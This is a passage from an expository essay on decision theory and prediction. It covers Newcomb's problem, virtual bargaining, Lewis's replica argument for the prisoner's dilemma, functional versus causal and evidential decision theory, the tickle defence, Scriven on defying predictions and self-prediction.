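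In Newcomb's problem, no outcome is best for both the agent and the predictor, so solution thinking doesn't reveal what the agent will do. Suppose the predictor cares only about being right. It would be content if the agent took only the opaque box and found it full, and the agent would much prefer this to leaving with $1,000. But the agent would do better still by taking both boxes when the opaque one is full, and then the predictor would be wrong.

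### Virtual bargaining

In *The Paradox of Social Interaction*, Chater, Zeitoun and Melkonyan (2022) propose "virtual bargaining" for cases in which people's interests partly conflict. Each person asks what they would all agree to do if they could discuss it, then does their part. People can imagine the discussion explicitly or, as *Contractualist Moral Cognition* adds, behave as if it had taken place.

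In the main example, two people have to sit opposite each other at a small square table by the sea. One chair has a splendid view, the chair opposite has none, and the other two have partial views. Where the people will sit depends on who they are. Two friends will probably take the chairs with partial views. A chief executive will take the best seat and a new employee the worst, without either saying a word. It would be generous of the executive to offer the employee the best seat, but the employee can't simply take it.

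To make such predictions precise, a theorist needs an account of how people bargain. Chater and his colleagues have mostly used one by the mathematician John Nash. It takes what each person would gain compared with failing to agree, multiplies the two gains together, and selects the agreement with the highest product. Suppose one diner has not seen the sea for years and the other sees it every day. With some invented numbers for their gains, the sum looks like this:

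| Seating | Visitor's gain | Local's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor gets the sea view | 30 | 4 | 120 |
| Both get a partial view | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Local gets the sea view | 1 | 6 | 6 |

The visitor gets the view because it matters much more to her than to the local. But this has to be common knowledge between them. If each has looked up where the other lives without the other knowing, the local will think the visitor rude for heading straight to the best chair. The visitor can prevent this by remarking, on the way to the table, that she hasn't seen the sea for twenty years.

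A virtual bargain can produce the right prediction from mistaken beliefs. Chater and his colleagues describe students who all privately dislike heavy drinking but think everyone else approves of it. Each expects the group to agree on a night of heavy drinking, so each goes along with it. A predictor who shared their mistake would correctly predict the heavy drinking but be wrong about what any of them wanted.

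Virtual bargaining therefore covers more cases than solution thinking, but the predictor has to know much more. The payoffs are enough to predict a choice in Hi-Lo, but at the restaurant the predictor also needs to know how powerful each person is, how they feel about each other, and what they openly know.

### Understanding people without predicting them

Morton goes further in *Folk Psychology is not a Predictive Device*. He accepts that people know a great deal about what others will do, but he doubts that their decisions usually depend on predictions of specific acts. Most philosophers assume that people think about one another's minds mainly to make such predictions, which they then use to decide what to do themselves.

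In one of his examples, Wilma has agreed to meet Dashiel at a restaurant at seven. Dashiel rarely keeps his promises, and Wilma thinks he probably won't come. She can think of twelve other places where he might be, but none is more likely than the restaurant, so she goes there. In another, Xantippe posts a rare stamp to a buyer who has promised to send the money at the same time. She doesn't know whether he will pay, but she acts as though he will. Meanwhile, she asks other collectors about his reputation in case she has to recover the stamp.

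Morton distinguishes predictions, which people make first and use in their decisions, from expectations, which they form as a result of deciding. A frightened child who runs to a parent expects the parent to do something that will help, but she has not predicted whether the parent will stand still, come towards her or lead her somewhere safe.

Morton thinks people can manage with little prediction because they share standards for what to do and how to describe it. They have an incentive to meet these standards, since others may treat someone as dangerous if they can't understand her motives. So people learn to act in ways that others can anticipate. Competence is therefore partly social, because a person is easier to predict if she has learned to solve problems the way her neighbours do.

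Shared descriptions can also change what people do. Suppose two neighbours can each help dig a well. Each person who digs provides water worth 3 to each neighbour, at a cost of 2 to the digger. If both dig, each gains 4. If only one digs, the digger gains 1 and the other gains 3. Each does better by digging, whatever the other does. If the cost rises to 4, each gains 2 if both dig, but a lone digger loses 1 while the other still gains 3, so the neighbours are now in a prisoner's dilemma. Morton argues that people seldom notice such a change. They think of the job as digging a well together, which is normally worth doing, so they dig and expect each other to dig.

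Some of Morton's own examples show that people do need predictions when they aren't cooperating. In *Folk psychology does not exist*, he mentions a buyer who is about to spend her savings on an expensive house and wants to know whether other people will pay as much for it in five years. She can't negotiate with them or settle on a shared plan, so she has to forecast what they will do before she decides. Dennett's Earthling predicted that the car and the wine would arrive without taking part in the dinner.

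Morton can reply that even exploiting people requires understanding the concepts they think with, and that these concepts exist because people need to cooperate. This may well explain where folk psychology comes from, but the exploiter still uses it to predict. Experimental evidence also suggests that people rely on more than one method. Colombo and Guala (2021), in *Coordination without meta-representation*, report that people think about one another's beliefs less often in coordination tasks than in competitive ones. Morton is probably right about much of everyday cooperation, but his claim is too broad as an account of what folk psychology is for.

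Newcomb's predictor needs a prediction in Morton's strict sense, because it has to fill the box or leave it empty before the agent chooses. An expectation like Wilma's would not be enough, since she acted on it while thinking it would probably not be met. The predictor also gets little help from shared standards, because no society has customs for meeting a Newcomb predictor as it might for a common event like meeting someone for dinner.

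### The argument from an obvious answer

The predictor might not need to rely on a custom if the problem has an obvious answer. Some one-boxers use this point against two-boxers who say that taking two boxes is plainly rational but that no predictor could foresee the choice. If any rational agent can see that she should take both boxes, then anyone who knows an agent is rational can predict by reasoning alone that she will take both. A two-boxer who finds the dominance argument overwhelming therefore can't dismiss the predictor as unrealistic, at least for agents as rational as himself.

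The objection succeeds against anyone who holds both views, but it depends on the answer being obvious to the agent. A chess problem can have only one right answer that most players miss, and a predictor who has found it still won't know what most players will do. The agent must also act on the answer, and the predictor must have reason to think she will.

The argument is neutral between one-boxing and two-boxing. A causal decision theorist can accept all of it and say that the predictor will foresee that she will take both boxes and leave the opaque one empty, and that taking the $1,000 is still the best she can do. Likewise, anyone who thinks one-boxing is obviously right should expect a predictor to foresee that a rational agent will one-box.

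A predictor who foresees only the obvious answer may also have a misleading record. If all the agents it meets are two-boxers, it can be right every time by leaving every box empty. Its perfect record would then be no reason to take one box, because a one-boxer would find nothing either. Let *a* be the probability that the predictor fills the box for an agent who takes one box, and *b* the probability that it fills the box for an agent who takes both. By the evidential calculation, the options are worth:

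- One-boxing: *a* × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: *b* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

One-boxing is better only if *a* exceeds *b* by more than 0.001. The 50.05% threshold assumes that the predictor is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. If the predictor can't tell them apart, *a* equals *b*, and even evidential decision theory recommends taking both boxes.

### When experts disagree

The people who have studied Newcomb's problem most closely don't agree that it has an obvious answer. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. On Newcomb's problem, 714 of them, or 40%, skipped the question or weren't familiar enough with it to answer. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* give these figures for the other 1,071:

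| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Accept or lean towards two boxes | 39.03% |
| Accept or lean towards one box | 31.19% |
| Other | 30.81% |

The shares add up to slightly over 100% because respondents could choose more than one answer. Suppose a predictor knew only that an agent was a philosopher who had chosen one side or the other. Its best strategy would be to always guess two-boxing, which would be right about 56% of the time. That accuracy is not enough, because the predictor treats everyone alike and would never fill the box.

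Opinion also varies between groups. *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem*, a LessWrong post, covers all the polls that the researchers Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein could find. Professional philosophers mostly favoured two boxes, especially those who specialize in decision theory. By the post's interpretation, other groups favoured one box about as strongly as the philosophers favoured two. Knowing that an agent is an expert therefore changes the best guess but doesn't remove much of the uncertainty.

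These figures make it hard to define a competent deliberator. If reasoning without serious error meant reaching the right answer to Newcomb's problem, one side would be incompetent, and predictors would have to settle the dispute before they could identify a competent agent. Morton's oracle would also have to take a side, because Morton assumes that every situation has a best act.

It makes more sense to judge competence by the standard of choice that an agent accepts. A one-boxer is competent if she does the evidential calculation correctly and acts on it, and a two-boxer is competent if he applies the dominance principle correctly and acts on it. Someone who knows which standard they accept can then easily predict their choices, even if that standard is mistaken. An agent who chose "other" in the survey may think just as carefully but be much harder to predict.

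A predictor therefore needs evidence about the agent's standard. Suppose it has the agent's answer to an old questionnaire, and such answers match people's eventual choices 80% of the time, for one-boxers and two-boxers alike. By the evidential calculation, one-boxing is then worth $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000. The questionnaire contains almost no information about the agent's brain, but it is far more useful to the predictor than knowing that she is intelligent, well informed and wants money.

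## What one agent's choice shows about another's

A predictor can rely on something as simple as an old questionnaire, but the evidential argument for one-boxing works only if the agent's choice gives her evidence about the prediction. Lewis's claim that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem likewise depends on one prisoner's choice being evidence about the other's.

### From a predictor to a fellow prisoner

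Lewis starts with what the two problems have in common. Tanya can take a thousand dollars or leave it, and nothing she does affects whether she also gets a million. The problems differ only in the condition for getting the million, which he changes one step at a time:

1. Tanya gets the million if and only if someone predicts that she will leave her thousand. The prediction doesn't have to come first, since scientists also say that a new theory "predicts" results they already had.
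2. She gets the million if and only if some potentially predictive process has an outcome that would justify this prediction. Nobody has to make the prediction. A computer might send a pulse of current to a machine that puts the money in the box, without anyone forming a belief about Tanya.
3. She gets the million if and only if a replica of her, in a replica of her situation, leaves its thousand. Running a replica is the clearest example of a potentially predictive process.
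4. She gets the million if and only if Cinque leaves his thousand. The easiest replica of a person to find is another person in the same situation.

The fourth condition is the one in the prisoner's dilemma. It follows from the third because Lewis uses "replica" broadly, for anything similar enough to an agent that its choice is evidence about the agent's. His examples include an atom-for-atom duplicate, a scale model, beads on an abacus and neurons firing in someone else's brain. By this standard, Omar's off-line simulation of Ruth was a replica of her. A replica doesn't have to be rational, since two prisoners may be alike because they tend to make the same mistakes.

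At the third step, Lewis sets aside all predictive processes other than simulation, "if such there be". A gene test or an opinion poll can predict a choice without replicating anyone's reasoning. These methods fit his second condition, but they lead to different advice under some theories of choice.

### How alike the prisoners must be

Let s be the probability that Cinque leaves his thousand if Tanya leaves hers, and t the probability that he takes his if she takes hers. Both are Tanya's own estimates. By the evidential calculation, her options are worth:

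- Leaving the thousand: s × $1,000,000
- Taking the thousand: (1 − t) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Leaving it is better if s + t − 1 is greater than 1,000/1,000,000. Adding 1 to both sides and dividing by 2 gives a condition on the average of s and t:

(s + t)/2 > 1/2 + 1,000/(2 × 1,000,000) = 0.5005

Because only the average matters, Cinque can be a very poor replica of Tanya when she leaves her thousand. Suppose he is certain to take his thousand if she takes hers, but has only a 0.2% chance of leaving his if she leaves hers. Her expected payoff is then $2,000 if she leaves the thousand and $1,000 if she takes it.

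The threshold is low because the million is worth much more than the thousand. Lewis's general formula is (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. In the version of the dilemma used for Hofstadter's argument, a player gains 1 by defecting and 2 if the other player cooperates, so r is one half and the threshold rises to 75%. A stranger may well not be a good enough replica to meet that threshold. Below it, evidential and causal decision theorists agree that both players should defect.

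Tanya's choice can be evidence about Cinque's simply because they are both people. Suppose she has no idea what share of people would leave the thousand and considers every share equally likely. Her own choice is then her first data point. By Laplace's rule of succession, the probability that Cinque leaves his thousand is 2/3 if she leaves hers and 1/3 if she takes it. Social projection is therefore reasonable for someone who has no other evidence.

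The more people Tanya has seen choose, the less she can infer about Cinque's choice from her own. After she has seen n other people choose, her choice changes the probability for Cinque's by only 1/(n + 3). Once n is greater than 997, the change is less than 0.001, and even an evidential decision theorist should take the thousand. This calculation treats Tanya and Cinque as random members of the same population. If they share something that most people don't, such as a teacher who convinced them both, her choice can remain informative no matter how many strangers she has observed.

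### Bermúdez's objection

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez objected in 2013 that when Lewis turns the prisoner's dilemma into a Newcomb problem, it stops being a prisoner's dilemma. Bermúdez argued that Tanya can see Cinque's choice as a prediction of hers only if she is confident that they are similar enough to be replicas. But then she can't take seriously the two outcomes in which they choose differently, and Bermúdez thought that a player who considers only two of the four outcomes possible is not in a prisoner's dilemma.

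Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, replied that this argument is unsound and that Lewis was right. The 0.5005 threshold supports him. If Tanya thinks Cinque will match her 51% of the time, leaving the thousand is worth $510,000 and taking it is worth $491,000 by the evidential calculation. So the two theories disagree even though she thinks a mismatch is nearly as likely as a match.

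Bermúdez's objection is more plausible for near-perfect twins. But a near-perfect predictor makes two of the four outcomes in Newcomb's problem just as unlikely, and nobody concludes that the agent is facing a different problem.

Tanya's beliefs about Cinque do matter, but confidence that they will match is not enough. The philosopher Howard Sobel made this point in 1985. Suppose Tanya is 95% sure that she will take her thousand and, for unrelated reasons, 95% sure that Cinque will take his. The probability that they match is

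0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%

But if she left her thousand, she would still be 95% sure that he would take his. So s is 5%, t is 95%, and their average is 50%. Her choice gives her no evidence about his, even though she is confident that the two choices will match.

Woodward's *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem* (2006) disputes Lewis's remark that prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life". The common ones, such as trade disputes and arms races, go on for many rounds, and a player who always defects may do badly. This is a fair criticism of the remark, but it doesn't affect the rest of Lewis's argument, which excludes repeated games. His second shared condition was that Tanya can't affect whether she gets the million, and in a repeated game she can influence what Cinque does later.

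### Four ways to predict one choice

Suppose Ruth is facing Newcomb's problem, and the contents of the opaque box depend on one of these four predictors:

- **An exact copy.** A laboratory runs a copy of Ruth in a copy of her situation and fills the box if the copy takes one box. Because of occasional computer faults, it is right 99% of the time.
- **Omar.** He has learned what Ruth wants and by what standard she chooses. He works through the problem by that standard and is right 90% of the time.
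- **A geneticist.** She tests Ruth for a gene that half the population carries and fills the box for carriers. In this population, 80% of carriers take one box and 80% of non-carriers take both.
- **A pollster.** He knows only that most people take both boxes, so he leaves the opaque box empty for everyone.

A causal decision theorist advises Ruth to take both boxes in all four cases, unless she suspects that she is the copy. An evidential decision theorist advises her to take one box if the predictor is the copy, the geneticist or Omar, but both boxes if it is the pollster, because then the opaque box will be empty whatever she does.

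The copy's act is very closely tied to Ruth's choice because the copy goes through everything she goes through. If she decides by counting letters, the copy counts the same letters, while Omar would still be thinking about the money. This is why Aaronson thought a reliable predictor needed a copy.

Omar's prediction therefore has a narrower link to Ruth's choice, but the link is of a similar kind when her reasons determine what she does. He expects her to take one box because her reasons favour it by her standard, and she takes one box for the same reasons. If those reasons had favoured taking both boxes, his prediction and her choice would both have been different.

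The geneticist's correct predictions have a different explanation. The gene may make Ruth more receptive to certain arguments, but the test doesn't depend on those arguments. If Ruth had come across a much better argument for taking both boxes, the test result would have been the same.

Omar and the geneticist each know only a few facts about Ruth, and neither has a model of her brain. But Omar has more in common with the copy than with the geneticist. This difference between Omar and the geneticist does not affect the advice that evidential and causal decision theorists give Ruth.

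### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose a theory that does use it. They ask an agent to think of her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function that turns her beliefs and aims into an action. She should choose the output that would lead to the best outcome if this function produced it. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, uses a dagger for this kind of "if", which gives a formula like those for the other two theories:

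EU(A) = Σ P(S † A) × U(A and S)

Here P(S † A) is the probability that state S would hold if the agent's decision procedure, in this situation, had the output A.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate functional decision theory with the prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, in which a causal decision theorist defects. A functional decision theorist cooperates because she sees that her twin is reasoning the same way, so each will get $1,000,000 if that reasoning leads to cooperation and $1,000 if it leads to defection. Hofstadter's superrational players think similarly, but they infer from their rationality alone that they will make the same choice.

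An evidential decision theorist also cooperates with her twin. But she treats her choice as evidence of her twin's whatever explains the match, while the functional theorist does so only if the match comes from a shared procedure. Two working calculators will both show that 6,288 + 1,048 = 7,336, even if their designs differ. Yudkowsky and Soares say that both results "subjunctively depend" on the same function. But if both calculators happen to be pink, neither colour subjunctively depends on the other, because one would still be pink if the other were green.

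They argue that a good predictor in Newcomb's problem is like the second calculator, because it contains an accurate representation of the agent's decision function, such as a computer simulation, a mental model or notes on paper. On this view, Ruth and Omar evaluate the same procedure. In the earlier notation, Ruth's choice is g(R(x)), the result of applying her way of choosing to her reasons, and Omar works out g(R(x)) before she does. If he sometimes makes mistakes, the dependence between his prediction and her choice weakens but does not disappear.

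Soares has since pointed out that this procedure is far smaller than the whole mind. Two strangers who recognize the same simple game and do the same calculation will make the same choice, although they would draw completely different pictures on a whiteboard. A predictor might know how many boxes someone will take without knowing what she would draw. Soares accepts that when someone is still wavering, her choice depends on much more of her mind, including whichever argument she heard last. Omar would find such a person harder to predict.

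In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares conclude that an agent who controls the output of her own algorithm also controls the output of her twin's, because both run the same algorithm. This is a broader notion of control than a causal decision theorist would accept, since neither twin's choice causally affects the other's.

Yudkowsky and Soares use a case like Nozick's inherited disease to show how a predictor differs from a correlation. A lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist would want to sign a binding contract to take one box before the predictor examines her, but she would see no point in a contract never to smoke, because it would not change whether she has the lesion.

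This test also separates Ruth's four predictors. If she signed a contract to take one box, the copy would be bound by it as well, and Omar would take it into account. The gene test and the poll would give the same results as before. This is the advice that follows under each theory:

| Predictor | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Both boxes | One box ($990,000 against $11,000) | One box |
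| Omar, who follows Ruth's reasons | Both boxes | One box ($900,000 against $101,000) | One box, if he is evaluating her procedure |
| Geneticist | Both boxes | One box ($800,000 against $201,000) | Both boxes |
| Pollster | Both boxes | Both boxes ($1,000 against $0) | Both boxes |

Functional and evidential decision theorists also disagree when the agent has already seen what the prediction was. In a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds a hitchhiker dying in the desert. He will take her to the city only if he expects her to pay him $1,000 when they arrive, and he can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once she is safe, a causal or evidential decision theorist has no reason to pay. The driver can tell, so he leaves her in the desert. A functional decision theorist would pay, so she gets the ride. In Mary's position, she would also keep her bargain with Peter.

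MacAskill describes a case in which this policy looks much less attractive. An agent must choose between two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb in the left box because she expected the agent to take the right one. The predictor would have left out the bomb if she had expected the agent to take the left box.

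According to functional decision theory, the agent should take the left box, because if her decision procedure chose it, there would almost certainly be no bomb in it. Someone who reasons this way will hardly ever find a bomb in the left box. But that doesn't help an agent who can see one there, and MacAskill thinks she should obviously pay the $100.

### When two thinkers run the same procedure

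Functional decision theory gives Ruth clear advice about Omar only if we can tell whether he is evaluating her decision procedure. MacAskill argues that most predictors would not evaluate the agent's decision procedure. One might base its prediction on nationality, knowing that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Another might paint the transparent box in the agent's favourite colour, expecting her to find it hard to leave behind. On the most natural reading of the theory, the agent should take both boxes in these cases. MacAskill objects that the original appeal of one-boxing did not depend on how the predictor worked.

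The old questionnaire is harder to classify. Suppose Ruth wrote years ago that she would take one box, and a clerk who has never thought about Newcomb's problem now fills the box because of her answer. If her answer came from the same procedure she will use today, she should take one box under functional decision theory. But her answer is also a record of past behaviour, which MacAskill counts as a mere correlation, and on that description she should take both. The questionnaire's accuracy doesn't settle which description is right.

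MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about which algorithm a physical system is running. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means "negative" in that country, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then negates the answer. If it means "positive", the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. Nothing inside the calculators determines which interpretation is correct.

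The same problem could make too many things depend on Ruth's choice. Under a suitable interpretation, some process in the US economy might count as running her decision procedure. She would then have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice, even though the economy has nothing to do with the boxes.

This objection is less serious for Omar than for the calculators. He fills the box if he concludes that Ruth will take only one, so his actions show what his conclusion means. But this doesn't establish how closely his reasoning has to resemble hers. He might do the full evidential calculation, or he might just remember that she usually agrees with a friend who takes one box. MacAskill imagines turning a gene-like process into a predictor through a series of tiny changes. One of these changes has to switch the functional theorist's advice from two boxes to one, and it is hard to believe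 that such a small change could matter so much.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises another problem in *On Functional Decision Theory*. If Ruth's procedure leads to one-boxing, then to evaluate two-boxing she has to imagine the same function giving a different output for the same input. This is as impossible as 6,288 + 1,048 having a different sum. Mathematicians usually suppose something impossible in order to derive a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. Ruth could then prove that the opaque box would be full if she took both boxes, and also that it would be empty.

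Yudkowsky and Soares accept that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions, and call this the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory. They point out that mathematicians can reason well about what would follow from a conjecture that may turn out to be impossible. This shows that people can reason sensibly when they are uncertain about mathematics, but it doesn't settle which other facts Ruth should keep fixed when she imagines a different output. Schwarz suggests that she could instead suppose she is the kind of person who takes both boxes, which is at least possible.

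### The causal theorist's reply

A causal decision theorist doesn't need to settle which predictors share Ruth's procedure, because the opaque box is already full or empty when Ruth chooses, however the predictor reached its conclusion. Schwarz adds that if the box is empty, someone who took only that box would get nothing. Saying that she would get a million gets the facts wrong about an ordinary box. He admits that with a very reliable predictor, people can also use "if she had taken one box" in a sense that assumes the predictor would have foreseen it. He thinks the ordinary sense, which keeps the box's contents fixed, is more natural, and it is the one that matters in causal decision theory.

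Functional decision theorists reply that they end up richer. Schwarz says this depends on which people you compare. Among people who see that both boxes are full, those who take both leave with $1,000 more than those who take one. One-boxers do better overall only because they are more likely to find both boxes full.

Yudkowsky and Soares also consider the objection that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. They grant that a predictor could make people rich for following any rule, such as always choosing the option that comes first alphabetically, without making that rule rational. They answer that such a predictor rewards a particular way of deciding, whereas Newcomb's predictor pays anyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reason. This difference makes Newcomb's problem fairer than the alphabet game, but it doesn't show that taking one box causes the box to contain money.

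Schwarz also points out that agents can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma without functional decision theory if they care about each other. Suppose Tanya values Cinque's money as much as her own. If she leaves her thousand dollars behind, she raises their combined winnings by $999,000 whatever he does, so the dominance argument now favours cooperation. This might explain why people evolved to cooperate, but it gives entirely selfish twins no reason to do so.

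The philosopher John Pollock argues in *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem* (2010) that the standard arguments for taking one box and for taking two are both incomplete, and that attempts to complete them rely on mistaken principles of choice. He thinks we can reach a fuller argument by considering how the predictor makes its prediction, and that this argument supports a form of causal decision theory.

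The geneticist example shows why the predictor's method could matter. If Ruth knows only that the predictor is usually right, she may feel that her choice must somehow make a difference. When she learns that the prediction relies on a gene test, she can see that the result would have been the same whatever she decided.

Omar's method is less helpful to the causal theorist, because his prediction does follow Ruth's reasoning. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) also examine what the problem assumes about the predictor, but they argue for taking one box. Ruth can therefore learn from a full description of the predictor's method why the prediction and her choice are correlated, without learning whether she should act on the correlation.

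### The tickle defence

Some evidential decision theorists think that their theory leads to two-boxing as well. Their argument is called the tickle defence. Imagine that Ruth feels a tickle in her little finger whenever the opaque box is full. Once she has noticed whether the tickle is there, her choice tells her nothing more about the box:

P(full | tickle and one-boxing) = P(full | tickle)

Even by the evidential calculation, she should then take both boxes, as the extra $1,000 is the only remaining difference between her options.

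Newcomb's predictor doesn't give the agent a tickle, but the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that her own beliefs and desires can serve the same purpose. A gene can influence a rational agent's choice only by influencing what she believes and wants. If she knows her beliefs and desires, she already has all the evidence that her choice could give her. In Nozick's example, once the man notices how strongly he is drawn to scholarship, becoming an academic gives him no further bad news about his father.

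Eells did not at first explain in detail how an agent reaches this self-knowledge. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, treats deliberation as a gradual process. Ruth estimates the probability that she will take both boxes and revises her estimate as she thinks. As before, one-boxing looks better to her as long as *a*, the chance of a full box if she takes one box, exceeds *b*, the chance if she takes both, by more than 0.001.

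As Ruth deliberates, she can become more confident that she will choose whichever option looks better at the moment. She can also learn about her own reasons, which makes her choice less informative and the gap smaller.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms had shown that this process can get stuck. In his model, the gap closes only as Ruth becomes certain of what she will do. For example, let q be the probability that she takes both boxes, and let the gap be 3.2 × q × (1 − q). At first she considers both choices equally likely, which makes the gap 0.8. One-boxing looks far better, so she becomes more confident that she will take one box. When she is about 99.97% confident, the gap has shrunk to 0.001 and the two options look equally good. If she became any more confident, two-boxing would look better and her confidence would fall back to that level, so she never becomes certain that she will take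 one box.

Huttegger asks why a rational person would stop thinking at this point. Ruth's choice is still correlated with the contents of the box, so she may have more to learn about her own reasons. In his model, the gap keeps shrinking even when the options look equally good. Suppose it starts at 0.8 and halves with each round of reflection. After nine rounds it is about 0.0016, and one-boxing still looks better. After ten rounds it is about 0.0008, and two-boxing looks better. From then on, Ruth becomes steadily more confident that she will take both boxes, and an evidential decision theorist gives her the same advice as a causal one.

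For the gap to close completely, Ruth's choice has to depend only on her beliefs, her desires and a decision rule she accepts. Huttegger calls this acting with integrity. If she thinks the predictor knows something about how she decides, and that she can't discover it by reflection, the gap may never fall below 0.001, and she may end up taking one box. He sees nothing irrational in this belief, but says an agent who holds it is not fully effective, because hidden factors influence what she does.

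Lewis granted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent who knows her own mind. He objected that a theory of choice should also guide people who aren't sure how strong their beliefs and desires are, or who don't always act on them. Huttegger answers that two theories should be compared in their best versions, and that whether people can follow them is a separate matter. That is reasonable for comparing theories, but Lewis's objection still applies to most people who might meet a predictor.

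If Ruth does know her own mind, her choice can still be evidence about what the copy did, but not about what Omar predicted. Omar's prediction depends only on her reasons. Once she knows these as well as he does, her choice gives her no further evidence about his prediction, so even an evidential decision theorist would advise her to take both boxes. The copy shares her slips and impulses as well as her reasons. If she decides to take both boxes but then suddenly takes only one, without knowing why, the copy has probably done the same.

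If Omar is evaluating Ruth's procedure, a functional decision theorist would still advise her to take one box, because that advice doesn't depend on how well she knows herself. If Ruth instead deliberates as Huttegger describes, Omar can follow each round of her reflection. He will foresee that she ends up taking both boxes and leave the opaque one empty, so she will get $1,000.

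## When each agent predicts the other

Omar followed each round of Ruth's deliberation, but she did not try to follow his. When each agent's best choice depends on the other's, both have to predict, and simulation leads to an infinite regress. Suppose Ann simulates Bob to find out what he will do. The simulated Bob decides by simulating Ann, who simulates Bob, and so on. Each simulation needs a result from the one inside it, and there is no innermost simulation, so Ann never gets an answer, however fast her computer is. Bob has the same problem if he simulates her.

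### An agent who defies predictions

In matching pennies, Ann wants to predict which side of his coin Bob will show, and he wants to stop her. If he tosses his coin, she will be right half the time. The philosopher Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that Bob can do better by working out what Ann predicts and then doing the opposite. His argument has three conditions:

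1. Bob chooses rationally between at least two options.
2. He cares more about proving Ann wrong than about which option he ends up with.
3. He knows what information Ann has about him, and he has time to work out what it implies about his choice.

Now suppose Ann's information implies that Bob will show heads. Bob has the same information, so he works out that she expects heads, and he shows tails. Her prediction is false, so her information either contains an error or doesn't imply anything about which side he will show. Learning more about Bob won't help Ann as long as he learns it too.

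More precisely, the second condition is that surprising Ann must be worth more to Bob than the difference in value between his best and worst options. Suppose someone will pay him $5 for showing heads and $3 for showing tails, and surprising Ann is worth another $3 to him. If she expects heads, he gets $5 by showing heads and $6 by showing tails, so he shows tails. If surprising her is worth only $1, tails gives him $4, so he shows heads even though he knows she expects it.

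Ann can't outwit Bob by working out her prediction and then reversing it, because Bob can work out that she will do this and defy her final prediction. A third person who knows what Ann predicts could correctly forecast that Bob will do the opposite. Scriven replies that Bob may want to defy this person too. If Bob has only two options, he can't defy both Ann and the third person when their predictions differ. In general, the number of predictors he can be sure of defying is one less than the number of options he has.

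Scriven concluded that human choices can be unpredictable even if they all have causes. Someone could explain afterwards why Bob showed tails, but nobody in Ann's position could have known beforehand that he would.

Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), found that Scriven's argument rests on a hidden premise that Ann and Bob can both have enough time for their calculations. Ann's failure is interesting only if she had enough time to finish hers, since otherwise a better predictor might have succeeded. Bob needs enough time to repeat her calculation. But the time each needs depends on how much calculating the other does.

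These needs could conflict. Suppose Ann has to do ten more steps than Bob is capable of, because she must follow his whole calculation and then draw a conclusion, while Bob has to do at least as many steps as Ann. If Bob can do 1,000 steps, Ann needs 1,010. But then Bob needs 1,010 too, which raises Ann's requirement to 1,020, and so on, so they can't both finish, however many steps each can do.

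| Who finishes | What happens |
|---|---|
| Only Ann | She predicts Bob's choice correctly |
| Only Bob | Ann has to guess, and Bob can find out that she is guessing |
| Neither | Both are guessing |

For any predictor there may be an avoider who can think for longer, and for that avoider a predictor who can think for longer still. Scriven wanted to prove the stronger claim that a single avoider could escape every possible predictor. Lewis and Richardson considered giving Bob unlimited time, but then Ann could have unlimited time too, and neither would ever stop unless Scriven's hidden premise is true after all.

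They found no reason to believe the premise and took the strangeness of Scriven's conclusion as a reason to reject it, but they did not prove it false. This is enough to undermine his proof, but an ordinary version of his point still holds. If Ann and Bob are equally good at this, she has no reliable way to predict him.

Bob can defy a prediction only if he can reproduce it by carrying out the predictor's calculation himself. Rummens and Cuypers therefore distinguish a predictor that is part of the universe from an imaginary observer outside it. Bob can't defy an outside observer's prediction this way, because he has no access to what that observer knows.

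Newcomb's problem gives the agent little reason to be an avoider. If Ruth learned that Omar expected her to take both boxes, she could prove him wrong only by taking the empty one and giving up $1,000. If she follows the dominance principle, she will take both boxes whatever she learns about his prediction, which makes her easy to predict.

### Predicting one's own choice

Ruth could try to work out Omar's prediction by first predicting her own choice. The encyclopedia article *Self Prediction* describes a regress in this attempt. An astronomer's prediction of a supernova doesn't affect the star, but Ruth can take her prediction of her own decision into account when she decides. If she does, she has to include the prediction among the causes of her decision and start her calculation again.

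The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi went further and held that a deliberating agent can't assign probabilities to her own options at all. One argument for this view uses bets. If Ruth thinks there is a 30% chance of rain, she should be willing to pay up to 30 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it rains. Now suppose she is choosing between tea and coffee, has no strong preference, and can buy a bet that pays a dollar if she has tea. She should pay almost any price below a dollar, because she can win the bet by ordering tea. So the price she would pay doesn't measure how likely she thought she was to have tea. Levi also argued that if she were certain she wouldn't have tea, tea would no longer be an option for her to deliberate about.

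One reply is that the bet changes what it is supposed to measure. A hot thermometer warms a small cup of water and so gives a false reading, but the water had a temperature before the thermometer went in. If Ruth has ordered coffee on nine of the last ten mornings, it would be odd if she couldn't use this as evidence about today. Levi's argument about certainty is harder to answer, but Ruth can be 90% sure that she will order coffee and still deliberate about what to order.

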